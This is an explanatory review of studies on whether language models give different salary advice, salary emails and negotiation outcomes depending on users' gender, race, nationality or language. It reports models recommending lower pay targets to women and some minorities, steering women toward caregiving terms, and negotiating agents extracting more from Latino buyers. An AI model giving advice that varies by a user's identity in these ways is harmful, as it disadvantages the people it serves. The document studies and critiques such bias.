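The limited newer evidence on pay is mixed. ASE's *Implications of AI in Compensation*, an article from an employers' association, describes a study in which models set hourly rates for profiles that differed only in gender, location or age. The study found no significant gender gap across hundreds of thousands of tests. However, the models' average rates were $30 to nearly $46 an hour, much higher than the $23.60 set by people.

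Evidence on names that suggest a foreign origin is especially limited. *LLM bias in salary recommendations across gender, age, and nationality* (Potipiti, 2026) provides a dataset in which models act as pay analysts and propose salaries for invented candidates, but the dataset's description reports no findings.

*Can AI Judge You?* (2026) tested 400 first names and separated South Asian names from other Asian ones, but the models scored résumés instead of setting pay. In one example, Nvidia's Nemotron gave the same orthopedic surgeon's résumé a median score of 78 under Hispanic men's names and 85 under South Asian women's names. An employer who based salaries on such scores would turn this difference into a pay gap. *RupeeBias* (Nair, Talaviya and colleagues, 2026) asked nine recent models about pay in India, but its prompts stated identities such as caste and region instead of using names,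 and these identities were mostly the asker's own.

*AI Advice Reinforces Traditional Gender Roles* (Born, Curhan and Bowles, 2026) tested four newer models' advice to job seekers, using names and matching pronouns. All four recommended higher salary targets to men.

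## Does the asker's identity change the pay and terms they are told to request?

In most tests of pay advice, models tell a man to request a higher salary than an equally qualified woman. The gap was around 1 percent in versions of ChatGPT from 2023 and 2024. In the four newer models that Born and colleagues tested for their October 2026 study, it ranged from $1,594 to $15,915. A few tests found gaps in women's favor, and there is less evidence on race. Very few tests changed only the name, because researchers usually stated the asker's identity or added pronouns.

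According to OpenAI's *ChatGPT and the price of work* (2026), people in the United States send ChatGPT nearly 3 million messages a day about pay. About a quarter of these ask only for a calculation, such as converting an hourly wage to a yearly salary, which leaves little room for the answer to vary with the asker's identity. Another 18.5 percent ask about a specific role and 11 percent about a role at a particular company. These questions are closer to what researchers have tested.

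### Pronouns in a 2024 test of ChatGPT

In *Asking an AI for salary negotiation advice is a matter of concern* (2024; published in PLOS ONE in 2025), Geiger, O'Sullivan and colleagues tested the advice ChatGPT gives to both sides of a salary negotiation. In one prompt, a recent graduate whom Google is hiring as a program manager in the San Francisco Bay Area asks what opening offer to make. In the other, the hiring manager asks what to offer the same graduate.

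The researchers varied the graduate's pronouns, university and major. Employee prompts stated the pronouns in a sentence such as "My pronouns are she/her", while employer prompts called the graduate "he" or "she". The researchers sent 7,600 different prompts to each of four versions of ChatGPT, 13 times each, for a total of 395,200 queries that cost $107.60.

The first two columns of figures show how much more ChatGPT recommended on average for "he" than for "she". The last column shows how much more it told employees to request than it told employers to offer.

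| ChatGPT version | Gender gap, employee asking | Gender gap, employer asking | Employee's figure minus employer's |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5, June 2023 | $847 | $331 | $4,321 |
| GPT-3.5, January 2024 | $783 | −$339 | $13,369 |
| GPT-4, April 2024 | $1,324 | $132 | $22,907 |
| GPT-4o, May 2024 | $809 | −$551 | $22,357 |

All four gender gaps in the advice to employees were statistically significant. None of the gaps in the advice to employers met the researchers' very strict threshold, although the two that favored women would have met the usual one.

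The difference between the advice to employees and to employers was 5 to 28 times as large as the gender gap in the advice to employees. Some difference makes sense, because each side normally opens with a figure in its own favor, but its size depended heavily on the model version. An employee and an employer who both followed the older GPT-3.5 would start about $4,300 apart, compared with almost $23,000 for GPT-4.

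The choice of version also mattered more than gender. GPT-4o's suggested pay requests for employees averaged $30,426 more than those from the January 2024 version of GPT-3.5, the one available without an account. A woman using GPT-4o would usually have received a much higher figure than a man using GPT-3.5. The gender gap still matters because it lowered women's figures in every version, whereas an outdated version lowers the figure for everyone.

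Most people would not have seen a gap of about $1,000, because the models tended to recommend multiples of $5,000. In three of the four versions, the median recommendation was the same for men and women, so the gap in the averages came from a minority of answers. In the fourth, GPT-4o, the median was $140,000 for men and $135,000 for women, although the averages differed by only $809.

The sentence about pronouns had an effect of its own. In every version, employees who gave no pronouns received a lower average figure than women who gave theirs, though the difference was clearly significant only for the two versions of GPT-3.5. In the study's largest pronoun effect, the newer GPT-3.5 recommended $3,936 more to people who gave "they/them" than to people who gave none. Stating pronouns evidently conveys something besides gender. The comparison between "he" and "she" avoids this problem because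 both prompts contain the sentence, but few people would include it in a real request.

Education had larger effects than gender. On average across the four versions, naming Harvard raised the recommendation by $7,100 compared with naming no university. A computer science major raised it by $5,991, and a history major lowered it by $12,558. An employer may have good reasons to pay more for a relevant degree, but some of the results are hard to defend. For example, naming Hogwarts, the school of magic in the Harry Potter novels, raised the recommendation by $1,397, slightly more than naming Northwestern University did.

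The university an asker names can also suggest their race. The older GPT-3.5 recommended lower pay for graduates of all six historically Black institutions in the test than for people who named no university. GPT-4 recommended higher pay for graduates of five of the six. Geiger and colleagues emphasize that a bias in one version may be absent or reversed in the next.

### Stated identities and earlier conversations

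Pronouns suggest only gender. In *Surface Fairness, Deep Bias* (2025), Sorokovikova, Eremenko and colleagues used stated identities to test ethnicity and migration status as well. The user in their prompts states an identity, such as "I am a Hispanic person", then asks what salary to request for a job in Denver, Colorado. The jobs were junior and senior specialist positions in business administration, engineering, law, medicine and social sciences. The researchers tested Claude 3.5 Haiku, GPT-4o Mini, Mixtral 8x22B and Qwen 2.5 Plus, and repeated each prompt 30 times.

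Each comparison was between two identities in the same category. There was one pair for sex, six pairs among four ethnic groups, and three pairs among "expatriate", "migrant" and "refugee". Testing these ten pairs for ten jobs on four models gave 400 comparisons, and 111 of them showed a significant difference. GPT-4o Mini had the fewest significant differences, with 21 out of 100, and Mixtral had the most, with 34.

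Sorokovikova and colleagues don't describe a correction for so many comparisons. Chance alone would produce about 20 significant results at the usual threshold, so most of the 111 significant results are probably real. The models tended to recommend lower salaries to women, people of color and refugees, and higher ones to expatriates, though the results were not all in the same direction.

The researchers then combined the identities with the highest averages into one persona and those with the lowest into another. The "male Asian expatriate" received significantly higher recommendations than the "female Hispanic refugee" in 35 of 40 combinations of model, field and seniority. This comparison is deliberately extreme, so it is weak evidence about the gap between two typical users. A model may also treat an expatriate as an experienced professional sent abroad by a company, and a refugee as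 someone who has had to start again without local references. Some of the difference may therefore reflect implied experience, which the prompt specified only as "junior" or "senior".

Tests of a model's knowledge would probably miss these gaps. When the same models were told to adopt an identity and answer multiple-choice exam questions, only 5 of 720 comparisons showed a significant difference in accuracy. Unlike an exam question, a salary request has no single correct answer, so the model has to estimate a suitable figure and can use the asker's identity to do so.

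Few people would describe themselves as a "male Asian expatriate" when asking about pay, but Sorokovikova and colleagues argue that a chatbot that remembers earlier conversations may already know such details. They did not test this. Kearney, Binns and Gal (2025) tested something similar in *Language Models Change Facts Based on the Way You Talk*. They added a question about pay to the end of each of 8,011 real conversations between people and chatbots, taken from a dataset that records each person's demographics. The question specified the job, company, location, education and experience.

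The two models Kearney and colleagues tested, Llama 3 70B and Qwen3 32B, recommended lower salaries to non-white users than to white users. But they recommended higher salaries to women than to men, the opposite of what Geiger and colleagues had found. The average gaps appear to have been no more than a few hundred dollars. Kearney and colleagues attribute them to differences in how people write. But the people in the dataset also chose what to talk about, and some may have mentioned their identity, so the experiment can't separate the effect of style from that of content.

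### Salary targets in newer models

Born, Curhan and Bowles ran two experiments on the advice language models give professionals preparing to negotiate a job offer. In the first, the asker stated their gender. The researchers modeled the prompts on questions from managers who had used an AI negotiation coach during executive courses at two US universities. The prompts gave few details about the asker, which left the models more freedom in what to recommend.

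The askers were marketing managers, information systems managers or management consultants, and were either 35 or 45 years old. Across 6,000 queries, the recommended salary was on average $2,408 higher for men (95 percent confidence interval: $2,097 to $2,720). The average was higher for men in all six combinations of age and occupation.

For the second experiment, Born and colleagues registered their hypotheses in advance and replaced the statement of gender with first names and matching pronouns. They sent 20,000 queries to each of four models: OpenAI's GPT-5.4-mini, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.6, Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash and Meta's Llama 3.3 70B. Each model recommended a target salary and a range, then ranked 25 terms the candidate could negotiate.

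All four models recommended significantly higher targets for men. The gap was $1,594 for Llama and $15,915 for Claude, and the pooled average was $5,820. The researchers advise against relying on the pooled figure because the models differ so much and the average depends on how they are weighted.

By a rough calculation, the average gap is only about $2,500 for the other three models, and including Claude more than doubles it. This assumes that, with equal numbers of queries, the pooled gap should be close to the simple average of the four models' gaps. Neither average describes a typical user's experience, which depends on which models people use. The more reliable result is that all four gaps were in the same direction.

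The recommended ranges were also wider for men, by $919 to $6,892 depending on the model. The difference was largest for Claude, with a range spanning $60,596 for men and $53,704 for women. Born and colleagues suggest the models encouraged men to consider a broader set of outcomes. Men's higher targets may explain part of the difference, because a range of, say, 15 percent either side of a target is wider in dollars when the target is higher.

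The two experiments can't show whether a name has more effect than an explicit statement, because the prompts also differed in other ways. Explicit labels may be more likely to trigger a model's safeguards. IBTimes UK's *More Women Are Turning to AI for Financial Advice* describes research in which adding "I am a woman" to a question lowered the share of savings GPT-5.2 recommended investing in stocks, while adding a racial label changed almost nothing. The researchers warned that safeguards may catch a racial label but miss subtler signs of race.

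The second experiment used only stereotypically white names, so it provides no evidence about race. It also used pronouns, so it doesn't isolate the effect of the name. Born and colleagues used several names for each gender and analyzed the results by name, but they acknowledge that perceived age or social class could still have contributed.

### When men do not get the higher figure

The gender gap favors men in some recent models but not in others. Nair and colleagues tested nine models using stated identities in India. The askers were technology workers and graduates who wanted to know what salary or raise to expect, what counter-offer to make, or what to charge as a freelancer. Claude Haiku 4.5 gave below-average figures to women and non-binary people, and above-average figures to men. Kimi K2.5, from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, gave men below-average figures and favored non-binary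 people.

Across 87 identities, including castes, religions, regions and disabilities, the figures that models gave two otherwise identical askers differed by 20.2 percent on average. The average was 8.1 percent for Gemini 3 Flash, 12.0 percent for Claude Opus 4.7, 19.0 percent for GPT-5.4 and 37.9 percent for Sarvam 105B, a model developed in India. Differences were usually largest between urban and rural askers.

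These percentages look far larger than the gaps in other studies, but they measure something else. For two figures a and b, Nair and colleagues calculated

difference = |a − b| / ((a + b) / 2) × 100.

The vertical bars remove the sign of each difference, so if one prompt favors women by 10 percent and the next favors men by 10 percent, the average difference is 10 percent, while the gap as other researchers measure it is zero. Random variation also raises the average. The researchers set the models' randomness to its minimum, but they don't describe repeating prompts with the same name or stated identity to measure how much variation remained.

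The formula exaggerates differences further when the question is about raises. If a model tells one asker to expect a 10 percent raise and another to expect 12 percent, the formula gives a difference of about 18 percent, but two equal salaries would differ by less than 2 percent after those raises.

The researchers checked whether the same groups kept getting lower figures by ranking the identities for each prompt and comparing the rankings. They used Kendall's W, which is 1 if every ranking is identical and close to 0 if the rankings are unrelated. Claude Opus 4.7 was the most consistent model, but its average was only 0.27 in English and 0.34 in Hinglish, a mixture of Hindi and English. Sarvam and DeepSeek V3.2 had the largest differences and the least consistent rankings. Much of the 20.2 percent therefore comes from differences that change from one prompt to the next, which still disadvantage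 the person who gets the low figure but are not a steady penalty on one group.

### Which terms to negotiate

Born and colleagues also examined what the models told people to request besides salary. In the first experiment, where the models wrote open-ended advice, standard benefits such as health insurance and retirement plans came up about equally often for men and women. But advice to women contained 80 percent of all mentions of childcare support and 69 percent of those of parental leave. Advice to men contained 61 percent of the mentions of stock options and other equity, and 89 percent of those of client engagement.

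These percentages are shares of each term's mentions, so the figure for childcare doesn't mean that 80 percent of women received advice about it. Even a rarely mentioned term could have a very uneven split.

The second experiment allowed a more exact comparison, because every model had to rank the same 25 terms. The researchers report the results as odds ratios. The odds of an event are the chance that it happens divided by the chance that it doesn't, so a 50 percent chance means odds of 1 and a 75 percent chance means odds of 3. An odds ratio divides the odds for one group by the odds for another. Here, a value above 1 means the models gave a term higher priority for women, and a value below 1 means they gave it higher priority for men.

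The last column illustrates each ratio with an invented example. It shows the percentage of women for whom a model would rank the term near the top if it did so for 50 percent of men.

| Term | Odds ratio, women to men | Women, if 50% of men |
|---|---|---|
| Remote or hybrid work | 2.32 | 70% |
| Parental leave | 2.26 | 69% |
| Flexible hours | 1.61 | 62% |
| Reduced hours or part-time work | 1.48 | 60% |
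| Salary increases | 0.75 | 43% |
| Severance package | 0.73 | 42% |
| Relocation assistance | 0.63 | 39% |
| Stock options or equity | 0.61 | 38% |

The models gave significantly higher priority to 10 terms for women and to 14 for men. Only wellness programs showed no significant difference.

A ranking exaggerates the contrast somewhat, because moving one term up moves others down. If a model ranks parental leave higher for women, salary increases may fall a place even if the model treats salary the same way for everyone. This can't explain the whole pattern, because in the open-ended advice a model could mention both parental leave and equity, and it still mentioned equity more often to men.

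To check whether the differences matched traditional gender roles, the researchers asked 500 US adults to rate each term on a scale from "breadwinner" to "caregiver", then compared the ratings with the difference in priority the models gave each term for men and for women. The more strongly people associated a term with caregiving, the more the models tended to favor it for women. The rank correlation was −0.71, where −1 would mean the two rankings were exact opposites. The pattern appeared in all four models.

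The estimate is uncertain because it rests on only 25 terms, with a 95 percent confidence interval from −0.86 to −0.45. The correlation doesn't explain why the models behave this way. Born and colleagues suggest that models may recommend what a man or a woman seems likely to approve of, but they say their experiments can't establish this. The cause could lie in the training data, in later training based on human feedback, or elsewhere.

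### Do accurate averages justify different advice?

Born and colleagues discuss an objection to calling these differences bias. On average, women may care more about flexible work and men more about pay. A model that has learned this would be predicting what the asker probably wants, which could be useful if it is right more often than not.

The researchers reply that the askers had not mentioned their families or preferences. Economists call it statistical discrimination to judge individuals by their group's average, even when that average is accurate. Advice based on the average doesn't suit a woman who has no interest in parental leave or a man who wants it.

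Second, they reply that preferences depend on circumstances, such as who is expected to look after children and how employers treat people who work flexibly. They cite research suggesting that men's and women's preferences for family-friendly terms become more similar when both are clearly told the long-term cost in pay. A model that relies on past preferences may therefore steer women toward choices that other women made without this information.

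The first reply is especially strong for a chatbot, which can ask users whether flexibility or money matters more, just as it can ask about their savings before giving investment advice. The objection also doesn't easily explain the salary gap, because wanting to work from home is not in itself a reason to request less money. A better defense of the lower figure is that it might be sensible tactical advice for women. Geiger and colleagues note that women often negotiate less aggressively because people discriminate against them when they bargain hard.

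But if that is the reason, the model's answer should include it. A woman who gets only a number can't decide whether the extra money is worth the risk, and she may take the number as an estimate of what the job pays. If many women follow such advice, employers may come to expect lower requests from women, which would make a higher request look even more aggressive.

The asker is unlikely to discover the difference in advice. Born and colleagues point out that an employer can compare the terms it offers men and women, but a candidate doesn't see the advice someone else received.

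### From advice to actual pay

None of these studies measured whether users follow the advice. Born and colleagues cite decades of research showing that people's expectations before a negotiation influence how they bargain and what they get, so the advice could plausibly affect outcomes. But a user may also check salary websites, ask a colleague or ignore the model, and the employer still has to agree. A higher request is not always better, since an unrealistic one may damage the negotiation.

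The consequences would also depend on what people ask the model. OpenAI reports that when it asked GPT-5.4 for the average US wage in an occupation and told it to use an official source, the answers differed from the official figures by 0.1 percent on average. OpenAI did not vary the user's identity, but identity has less room to affect the answer when there is a published figure. The gap may also disappear in other tasks related to pay, such as drafting a salary email, where tests that swapped names have found differences close to zero.

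Suppose the whole gap in the recommended target carried over into the starting pay of a man and a woman, and both then received raises of 3 percent a year. Over ten years, the woman would earn about $18,000 less than the man with Llama's gap and about $182,000 less with Claude's. The real effect is probably much smaller, because few people get exactly what they request. Measuring it would require an experiment that gives job seekers different advice and records the salaries they accept.

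## Does a name change how models negotiate?

Heierli and de Spindler (2026) found in *The Same Email, Signed Differently* that the name signed on a salary email has almost no effect on how much pay current models request in it. The models' judgments of the emails were less consistent, but much of that inconsistency may be due to chance. There is far less evidence on bargaining over several rounds, where a model also has to decide when to concede.

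### Salary requests under different names

Heierli and de Spindler gave each model a message from a recruiter and told it to write the candidate's reply, including a realistic annual salary range. The candidates were senior data analysts or senior project managers with five to seven years' experience. The English prompts placed the job in the UK and the German ones in Switzerland. In each language, the candidate had one of eight names, four women's and four men's. Only the name indicated the candidate's gender, unlike in most tests of pay advice.

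The models were OpenAI's GPT-5.4, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Google's Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, all with their default settings. They wrote 2,880 emails, 30 for each combination of model, language, job and name. The researchers used the midpoint of each salary range as the amount requested.

Salary requests in emails signed with women's names were lower on average, by £128 in English and 97 Swiss francs in German. Both gaps are below 0.2 percent of the salaries, and gaps this large would arise by chance more than half the time if names had no effect. The ranges were slightly wider for women's names, by £21 and 375 francs, but these differences could also be due to chance.

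The reported probability implies a margin of error of roughly 400 pounds or francs, so the test would probably have detected a gap of 1 percent. The true margin could be wider, because each language had only eight names and the researchers describe no adjustment for that. The lack of a clear gap is surprising for Claude Sonnet 4.6, which had the widest gender gap in Born and colleagues' test of pay advice.

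The choice of model mattered far more than the name. Claude's requests were the lowest, averaging about £76,500 in English and 127,300 francs in German. GPT-5.4's were the highest, at about £85,000 and 136,200 francs, and Gemini's were in between. A candidate who used GPT-5.4 would request about 11 percent more in the UK and 7 percent more in Switzerland than one who used Claude. Geiger and colleagues found a similar pattern among versions of ChatGPT.

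### The same email judged twice

In the second stage, each model evaluated its own emails. It judged every email twice, in separate runs, once with the original signature and once with a name of the opposite gender, while the rest of the text stayed the same. The model rated the email's professionalism, its likeability and the appropriateness of the salary request from 1 to 7, then recommended "proceed", "proceed with caution" or "do not proceed".

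Across 1,441 pairs, swapping the name changed the ratings by an average of 0.014 points for professionalism, 0.008 for likeability and 0.024 for appropriateness. None of these changes is distinguishable from zero, and the margins of error are only about a tenth of a point.

The recommendations were less stable. Swapping the name changed the recommendation category in 16.3 percent of pairs overall. The rate was 2.9 percent for Gemini, 21.9 percent for Claude and 24.1 percent for GPT-5.4. Claude's recommendations changed more often in German, and GPT-5.4's more often in English.

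These shifts may be due to chance rather than the names. Heierli and de Spindler report no same-name repeat, in which the model would judge an email twice with the same signature. Suppose a model that reads one email many times recommends "proceed" with probability q and "proceed with caution" the rest of the time. The chance that two separate runs disagree is then

chance of a change = 2 × q × (1 − q).

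If q is 86 percent, the two runs disagree 24 percent of the time. This alone would produce GPT-5.4's shift rate, even if the model ignored the name. Gemini's rate would require q to be about 98.5 percent. The large differences between the models may therefore reflect how random each model's judgments are, rather than how strongly each reacts to names.

Repeating each prompt with the same name would show how often the recommendation changes without a name swap. If GPT-5.4 also changed its recommendation in 20 percent of those repeats, the name swap would account for only about 4 of the 24 percentage points.

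Heierli and de Spindler describe the overall shift rate as statistically significant (p = 0.009 before correction for multiple tests, p = 0.036 after), but they don't explain what the test compared. The rate amounts to about 235 changed recommendations, and testing whether that number differs from zero would give a far smaller p-value. They may instead have tested whether the changes favored one gender, which would be better evidence of a name effect, but they don't report how many changes went in each direction.

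Although the average ratings are near zero, changing the name sometimes made a very large difference. In 225 pairs, it moved all three ratings by at least three points. GPT-5.4 produced 224 of these, 128 in English and 96 in German. The version with the woman's name scored lower in 126 pairs and higher in 99. If both versions were equally likely to score lower, a split at least this uneven would occur about 8 percent of the time, so this is weak evidence of a penalty for women.

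Each model judged about 480 pairs, and nearly half of GPT-5.4's contained a reversal. Yet its recommendation changed in only about 116 pairs, so at least 100 emails gained or lost three points on every rating but kept the same recommendation. That is hard to explain as a reaction to a name. GPT-5.4 may sometimes have treated 1 rather than 7 as the best score, which would flip the ratings without changing its assessment of the email. The paper doesn't discuss this possibility, but checking the ratings on identical repeats would probably reveal it.

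Inconsistent recommendations are a problem for candidates even if names have no effect. If a recruiter runs each email through Claude or GPT-5.4 only once, the recommendation depends partly on luck. The recruiter might also use a different model from the candidate, which the experiment didn't test.

### Agents that know each other's race and gender

In a 2026 paper in the journal *Mathematics*, Khaki and Choi studied a complete negotiation instead of a single email, using a game in which a buyer and a seller bargain over a price. Both players were agents running on GPT-4 Turbo, which newer models have long since replaced. The agents represented white, Black, Asian and Latino men and women. In some games an agent knew the other player's race and gender, and in others neither agent did.

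Whether buying or selling, agents made more profit when they knew the other player's race and gender than when they didn't. This doesn't in itself show bias against any group, because any extra detail about the other player might change how a model bargains. Giving some agents an irrelevant fact, such as the other player's favorite color, would test this.

Differences between groups are more informative. OwnYourAI's *Evaluating Fairness in LLM Negotiator Agents via Economic Games Using Multi-Agent Systems*, a vendor's summary of the study, reports that sellers made $1.03 more profit from Latino buyers than from white buyers, about 18 percent of the $5.85 they made in the blind games. Sellers also opened with higher prices for women and Latino buyers. The summary gives no sample sizes or margins of error, so it's unclear whether the difference is larger than chance would produce.

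Khaki and Choi describe the agents as "aware" of the other player's gender and race. This suggests that the agents were told both directly, but they could have inferred them from a name. The result is therefore not clear evidence that a name alone changes the outcome.

The researchers also tried to offset the bias by giving buyers an extra persona, an instruction about how to behave. According to OwnYourAI, the prompt told the buyer to "pretend to be desperate" and to plead for a lower price. These buyers made counteroffers about 13 percent lower and negotiated 23 percent longer. Their profit rose by $6.13 to $6.65.

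In *How Well Can LLMs Negotiate?*, Bianchi, Chia and colleagues (2024) had already found that pretending to be desperate could substantially raise one model's win rate against another. They tested GPT-4, GPT-3.5 and two early versions of Claude.

The gain from the persona is about six times the $1.03 gap, so it can more than compensate a Latino buyer. But it presumably works for white buyers too, so the gap could return if everyone used it. OwnYourAI notes that disparities persisted and that the method makes the disadvantaged person responsible for correcting them. That person would also have to know that the seller's agent was treating them differently and be willing to have an assistant beg for them.

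Few other bargaining tests vary the identity of the people involved, and multi-round tests that change only the names are especially hard to find. Some researchers leave identity out deliberately. *Can LLM Agents Price Competitively?* (Ahmed, Cai and colleagues, 2026) describes a simulated market called Bazaar, in which a model sells to 24 customers and sets a separate price for each. The customers have numbers instead of names so that any failures reflect the model's pricing skill rather than discrimination.

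Identifying customers by number is sensible for a test of skill, and a researcher could easily build a name-swap version by replacing the numbers with names and leaving the customers' preferences unchanged. The model in Bazaar keeps notes on each customer and revises its prices over about 80 rounds. Average profit per sale ranged from $0.40 to $2.39 across the models and settings tested, so a gap of 50 cents between two groups of names would be substantial. Ahmed and colleagues warn that customers' preferences can correlate with protected characteristics in real markets, and say companies should monitor the resulting prices.

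### Bargaining style and language

The word "persona" can be misleading in this literature, because it sometimes means a person's identity and sometimes only a way of behaving. Eom and Khandwekar (2026) use it in the second sense in *Cross-Lingual Persona Effects in LLM Negotiation*. They prompted "cooperative" buyers to concede readily and "headstrong" buyers to hold to their target price, and gave "neutral" buyers no extra instruction. None of these personas conveys the buyer's gender, race or nationality.

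The study is still relevant to people of different backgrounds because it also varied the language. Two copies of Gemini 3.6 Flash bargained over 12 items from an American classified-ads dataset, in English or Korean. The Korean version kept the US locations and dollar prices. The researchers also told half the sellers that they needed cash quickly. They attempted 432 negotiations and dropped two that their software couldn't read.

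The table shows the percentage of negotiations that ended in a deal.

| Buyer's persona | English | Korean |
|---|---|---|
| Cooperative | 98.6% | 98.6% |
| Neutral | 25.0% | 73.6% |
| Headstrong | 34.0% | 59.7% |
| All buyers | 52.5% | 77.3% |

Each column shows how the persona changes the results. In English, telling the buyer to cooperate raised the share of deals from 25 percent to nearly 99 percent. It also made the deals expensive for buyers, who paid almost the seller's full target price when the seller was in no hurry.

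Reading across a row shows the effect of language. It made no difference for cooperative buyers, who nearly always reached a deal, but neutral buyers reached one almost three times as often in the other language as in English. Much of that difference comes from English-speaking buyers walking away. With a neutral buyer and a seller in no hurry, 32 of the 36 English negotiations broke down. The buyer ended 28 of those, usually after treating a private target price as a strict limit.

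Prices differed too. Eom and Khandwekar put each agreed price on a scale from the buyer's target to the seller's target:

position = (agreed price − buyer's target) / (seller's target − buyer's target).

The average price was 0.513 in English and 0.263 in Korean. If a buyer hoped to pay $100 and the seller hoped for $200, those averages would be about $151 and $126. The researchers warn against concluding that Korean-speaking buyers generally get better prices, because the two averages cover different sets of deals. The comparison is fairer for cooperative buyers, since almost all of them reached a deal in both languages. Their average price was also lower in Korean, by 0.24 when the seller was in no hurry and by 0.32 when the seller needed cash. This suggests that the difference isn't only due to which negotiations ended in a deal.

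When the researchers repeated the experiment with Alibaba's Qwen3.7 Flash, Korean again produced more deals, but the difference was 14 percentage points instead of 25, and the margin of error extended to zero. They also translated the instructions along with the conversation, so "headstrong" may be a stronger or weaker instruction in Korean. Because the buyer and seller always used the same language, the experiment can't show which one caused the change.

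A user's language is a different cue from a name. A Korean name in an English prompt might have no effect, and an American writing in Korean might get the "Korean" result. Heierli and de Spindler's test has a similar limitation, because its English and German emails differed in job market as well as language. Persona instructions that improve a buyer's results in English, including the "desperate" persona that Khaki and Choi proposed as a remedy, need separate testing in other languages.

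### From the opening offer to the final price

Most name-swap tests of prices stop at the opening offer. When two models bargain, the final price appears to follow that offer closely. In *Counterparty Modeling is Not Strategy*, Cosentino, Shekkizhar and colleagues (2026) had two copies of the Qwen3-235B model negotiate a car sale with ten contract terms, including price, delivery date and warranty. The researchers randomly varied how much each term mattered to each side.

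In 123 negotiations over a sedan, the final price was only weakly related to how much either side cared about price. The first price proposed predicted the final price much better. If the models had bargained well, a buyer who cared a lot about price would have paid less and accepted worse terms on other issues.

Cosentino and colleagues did not assign the first price at random, so this pattern alone doesn't prove that the first price caused the result. Takenami, Huang and colleagues (2025) partly addressed this in an earlier experiment, reported in *How Does Cognitive Bias Affect Large Language Models?* They told some sellers to open above their target price and gave others no such instruction, running 322 negotiations in each condition for each of four models, including GPT-4o and Llama 3. With all four models, sellers who opened high got significantly better prices.

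In one example, a seller who opened at $2,550 for an apartment settled for $2,150. With the instruction, the seller opened $200 higher, at $2,750, and settled $300 higher, at $2,450. The final price may have risen by more than the opening because the instruction also made the seller bargain harder later on.

Warning the buyer about the tactic reduced its effect but did not remove it. Some reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering, were less affected. When both buyers had been warned and the seller opened at $2,850 for the same apartment, a GPT-4o buyer paid $2,400, while a buyer using OpenAI's o1 reasoning model paid $1,950. Without a warning, o1 was no less affected than GPT-4o on average, although QwQ, a reasoning model from Alibaba, was less affected than the model it was based on. Newer models may do better, but Cosentino and colleagues also used a reasoning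 model, and its final prices still followed the opening price.

A gap between the opening offers suggested for different names could partly carry through to the final price. Suppose a seller asks $300 for a bicycle, and the buyer opens at $61 or $226, the averages GPT-4 suggested for sellers with Black women's and white men's names. If the two sides split the difference between the asking price and the opening offer, the final price is $180.50 with the lower opening and $263 with the higher one. That $82.50 gap is half the $165 gap between the opening offers.

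The share that survives depends on who gives way faster. Suppose that in each round the seller gives up a fraction s of the remaining difference and the buyer gives up a fraction b. The seller then covers s / (s + b) of the distance in every round, and so the same share of the whole distance:

final price = asking price − [s / (s + b)] × (asking price − opening offer).

The gap between two final prices is therefore s / (s + b) times the gap between the opening offers. The next table applies this to the same bicycle.

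| How fast the seller gives way | Final price after $61 opening | Final price after $226 opening | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Half as fast as the buyer | $220.33 | $275.33 | $55.00 |
| As fast as the buyer | $180.50 | $263.00 | $82.50 |
| Twice as fast as the buyer | $140.67 | $250.67 | $110.00 |

The last row may be closer to how models behave when they act for sellers. In the car negotiations, sellers generally gave way more than buyers. When the two sides wanted different vehicle models, interiors, warranties or service packages, buyers got their choice in 63 to 91 percent of cases, depending on the feature. Sellers who gave way on the vehicle model or interior did not get a noticeably higher price in return.

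Sellers did worse when they were told what the buyer wanted. On a scale where 0 is the point of walking away and 1 is the ideal deal, the average seller's result fell from 0.446 to 0.402, and the average buyer's rose from 0.650 to 0.719. Khaki and Choi, by contrast, found that knowing the other player's race and gender helped whichever side had the information.

The calculation assumes the two sides reach a deal. A seller asking $300 might ignore an offer of $61, and a buyer's agent that treats a low target as a strict limit may walk away, as many of the English-speaking agents did. In either case, the seller loses the whole sale instead of part of the price.

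Negotiations that open with similar offers can also end at different prices. In Eom and Khandwekar's negotiations, the buyers' first offers differed between English and Korean by only about 2 percent of the distance between the two sides' targets. The Korean-speaking sellers then gave up about 35 percent more of that distance than the English-speaking ones and agreed to lower prices. If a name changed a model's concessions in the same way, a test that recorded only opening offers would miss the effect.

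## Do the gaps appear in ordinary chatbot use?

No study appears to have measured pay or price gaps in chatbots' answers to real users' requests. The closest evidence comes from OpenAI researchers, who replayed real ChatGPT requests under different names. Changing the name produced a stereotyped difference in roughly one case in a thousand. But they compared the answers as texts and did not compare the figures in them, so they could have missed a small, systematic difference in recommended pay.

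### Real requests under different names

Most tests of advice on pay and prices put a name in a short artificial prompt and ask for a single number. Real users rarely write that way, but a chatbot may already have their names. ChatGPT's memory feature stores details from earlier conversations, most commonly the user's name. *First-Person Fairness in Chatbots* (Eloundou, Beutel and colleagues, 2025) reports that ChatGPT had access to a name in about 15 percent of chats at the time of the study.

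The researchers took the first message of each stored chat and generated new answers to it, changing only the name in memory. For gender, they used 30 common American names, such as Jennifer and Michael. For race, they used the first names from Nghiem and colleagues' test of salary offers. They tested six OpenAI models, from GPT-3.5 Turbo to o1-preview, all since replaced by newer models.

In one public request, a user asked for five simple projects "for ece", which could mean early childhood education or electrical and computer engineering. ChatGPT suggested engineering projects 95 percent of the time when the user was named Anthony and about half the time when the user was named Ashley.

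Most of the requests were private, so the researchers did not read them. After software removed personal information, GPT-4o sorted the requests, compared the answers and reported only totals. It classified about a million requests, and roughly a third fit one of 66 common tasks. The employment tasks include career advice, cover letters and interview preparation, but none is specifically about salaries or negotiation. The researchers also dropped messages that revealed the user's name, gender or race, so the stored name was the only clue to gender or race in this test.

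Eloundou and colleagues also checked whether ordinary requests resemble the prompts in earlier fairness research. They mixed 18,900 prompts about decisions such as loans and housing with the same number of real chats, and had an algorithm divide them into two groups by content. The groups matched the prompts' sources in at least 99.7 percent of cases, so results from one kind of prompt may not carry over to the other.

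### How a second model judged the answers

The researchers showed GPT-4o each request with two answers, one written for a user with a woman's name and one for a user with a man's, without saying which was which. GPT-4o then decided whether giving the first answer to a woman and the second to a man would be a harmful stereotype, whether the reverse would be, or whether neither would. In an earlier version, the researchers told GPT-4o which answer was for which gender. It called almost any difference a harmful stereotype, and often did so again when they swapped the labels.

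The researchers scored each set of answers as follows:

stereotype score = (share of pairs that fit a harmful stereotype) − (share of pairs that fit its reverse).

The subtraction removes differences due to chance. Suppose ChatGPT suggested engineering half the time and education the other half to both Anthony and Ashley. In a quarter of pairs, Ashley would get education and Anthony engineering, which looks like a stereotype. In another quarter they would get the opposite, so the score would be zero.

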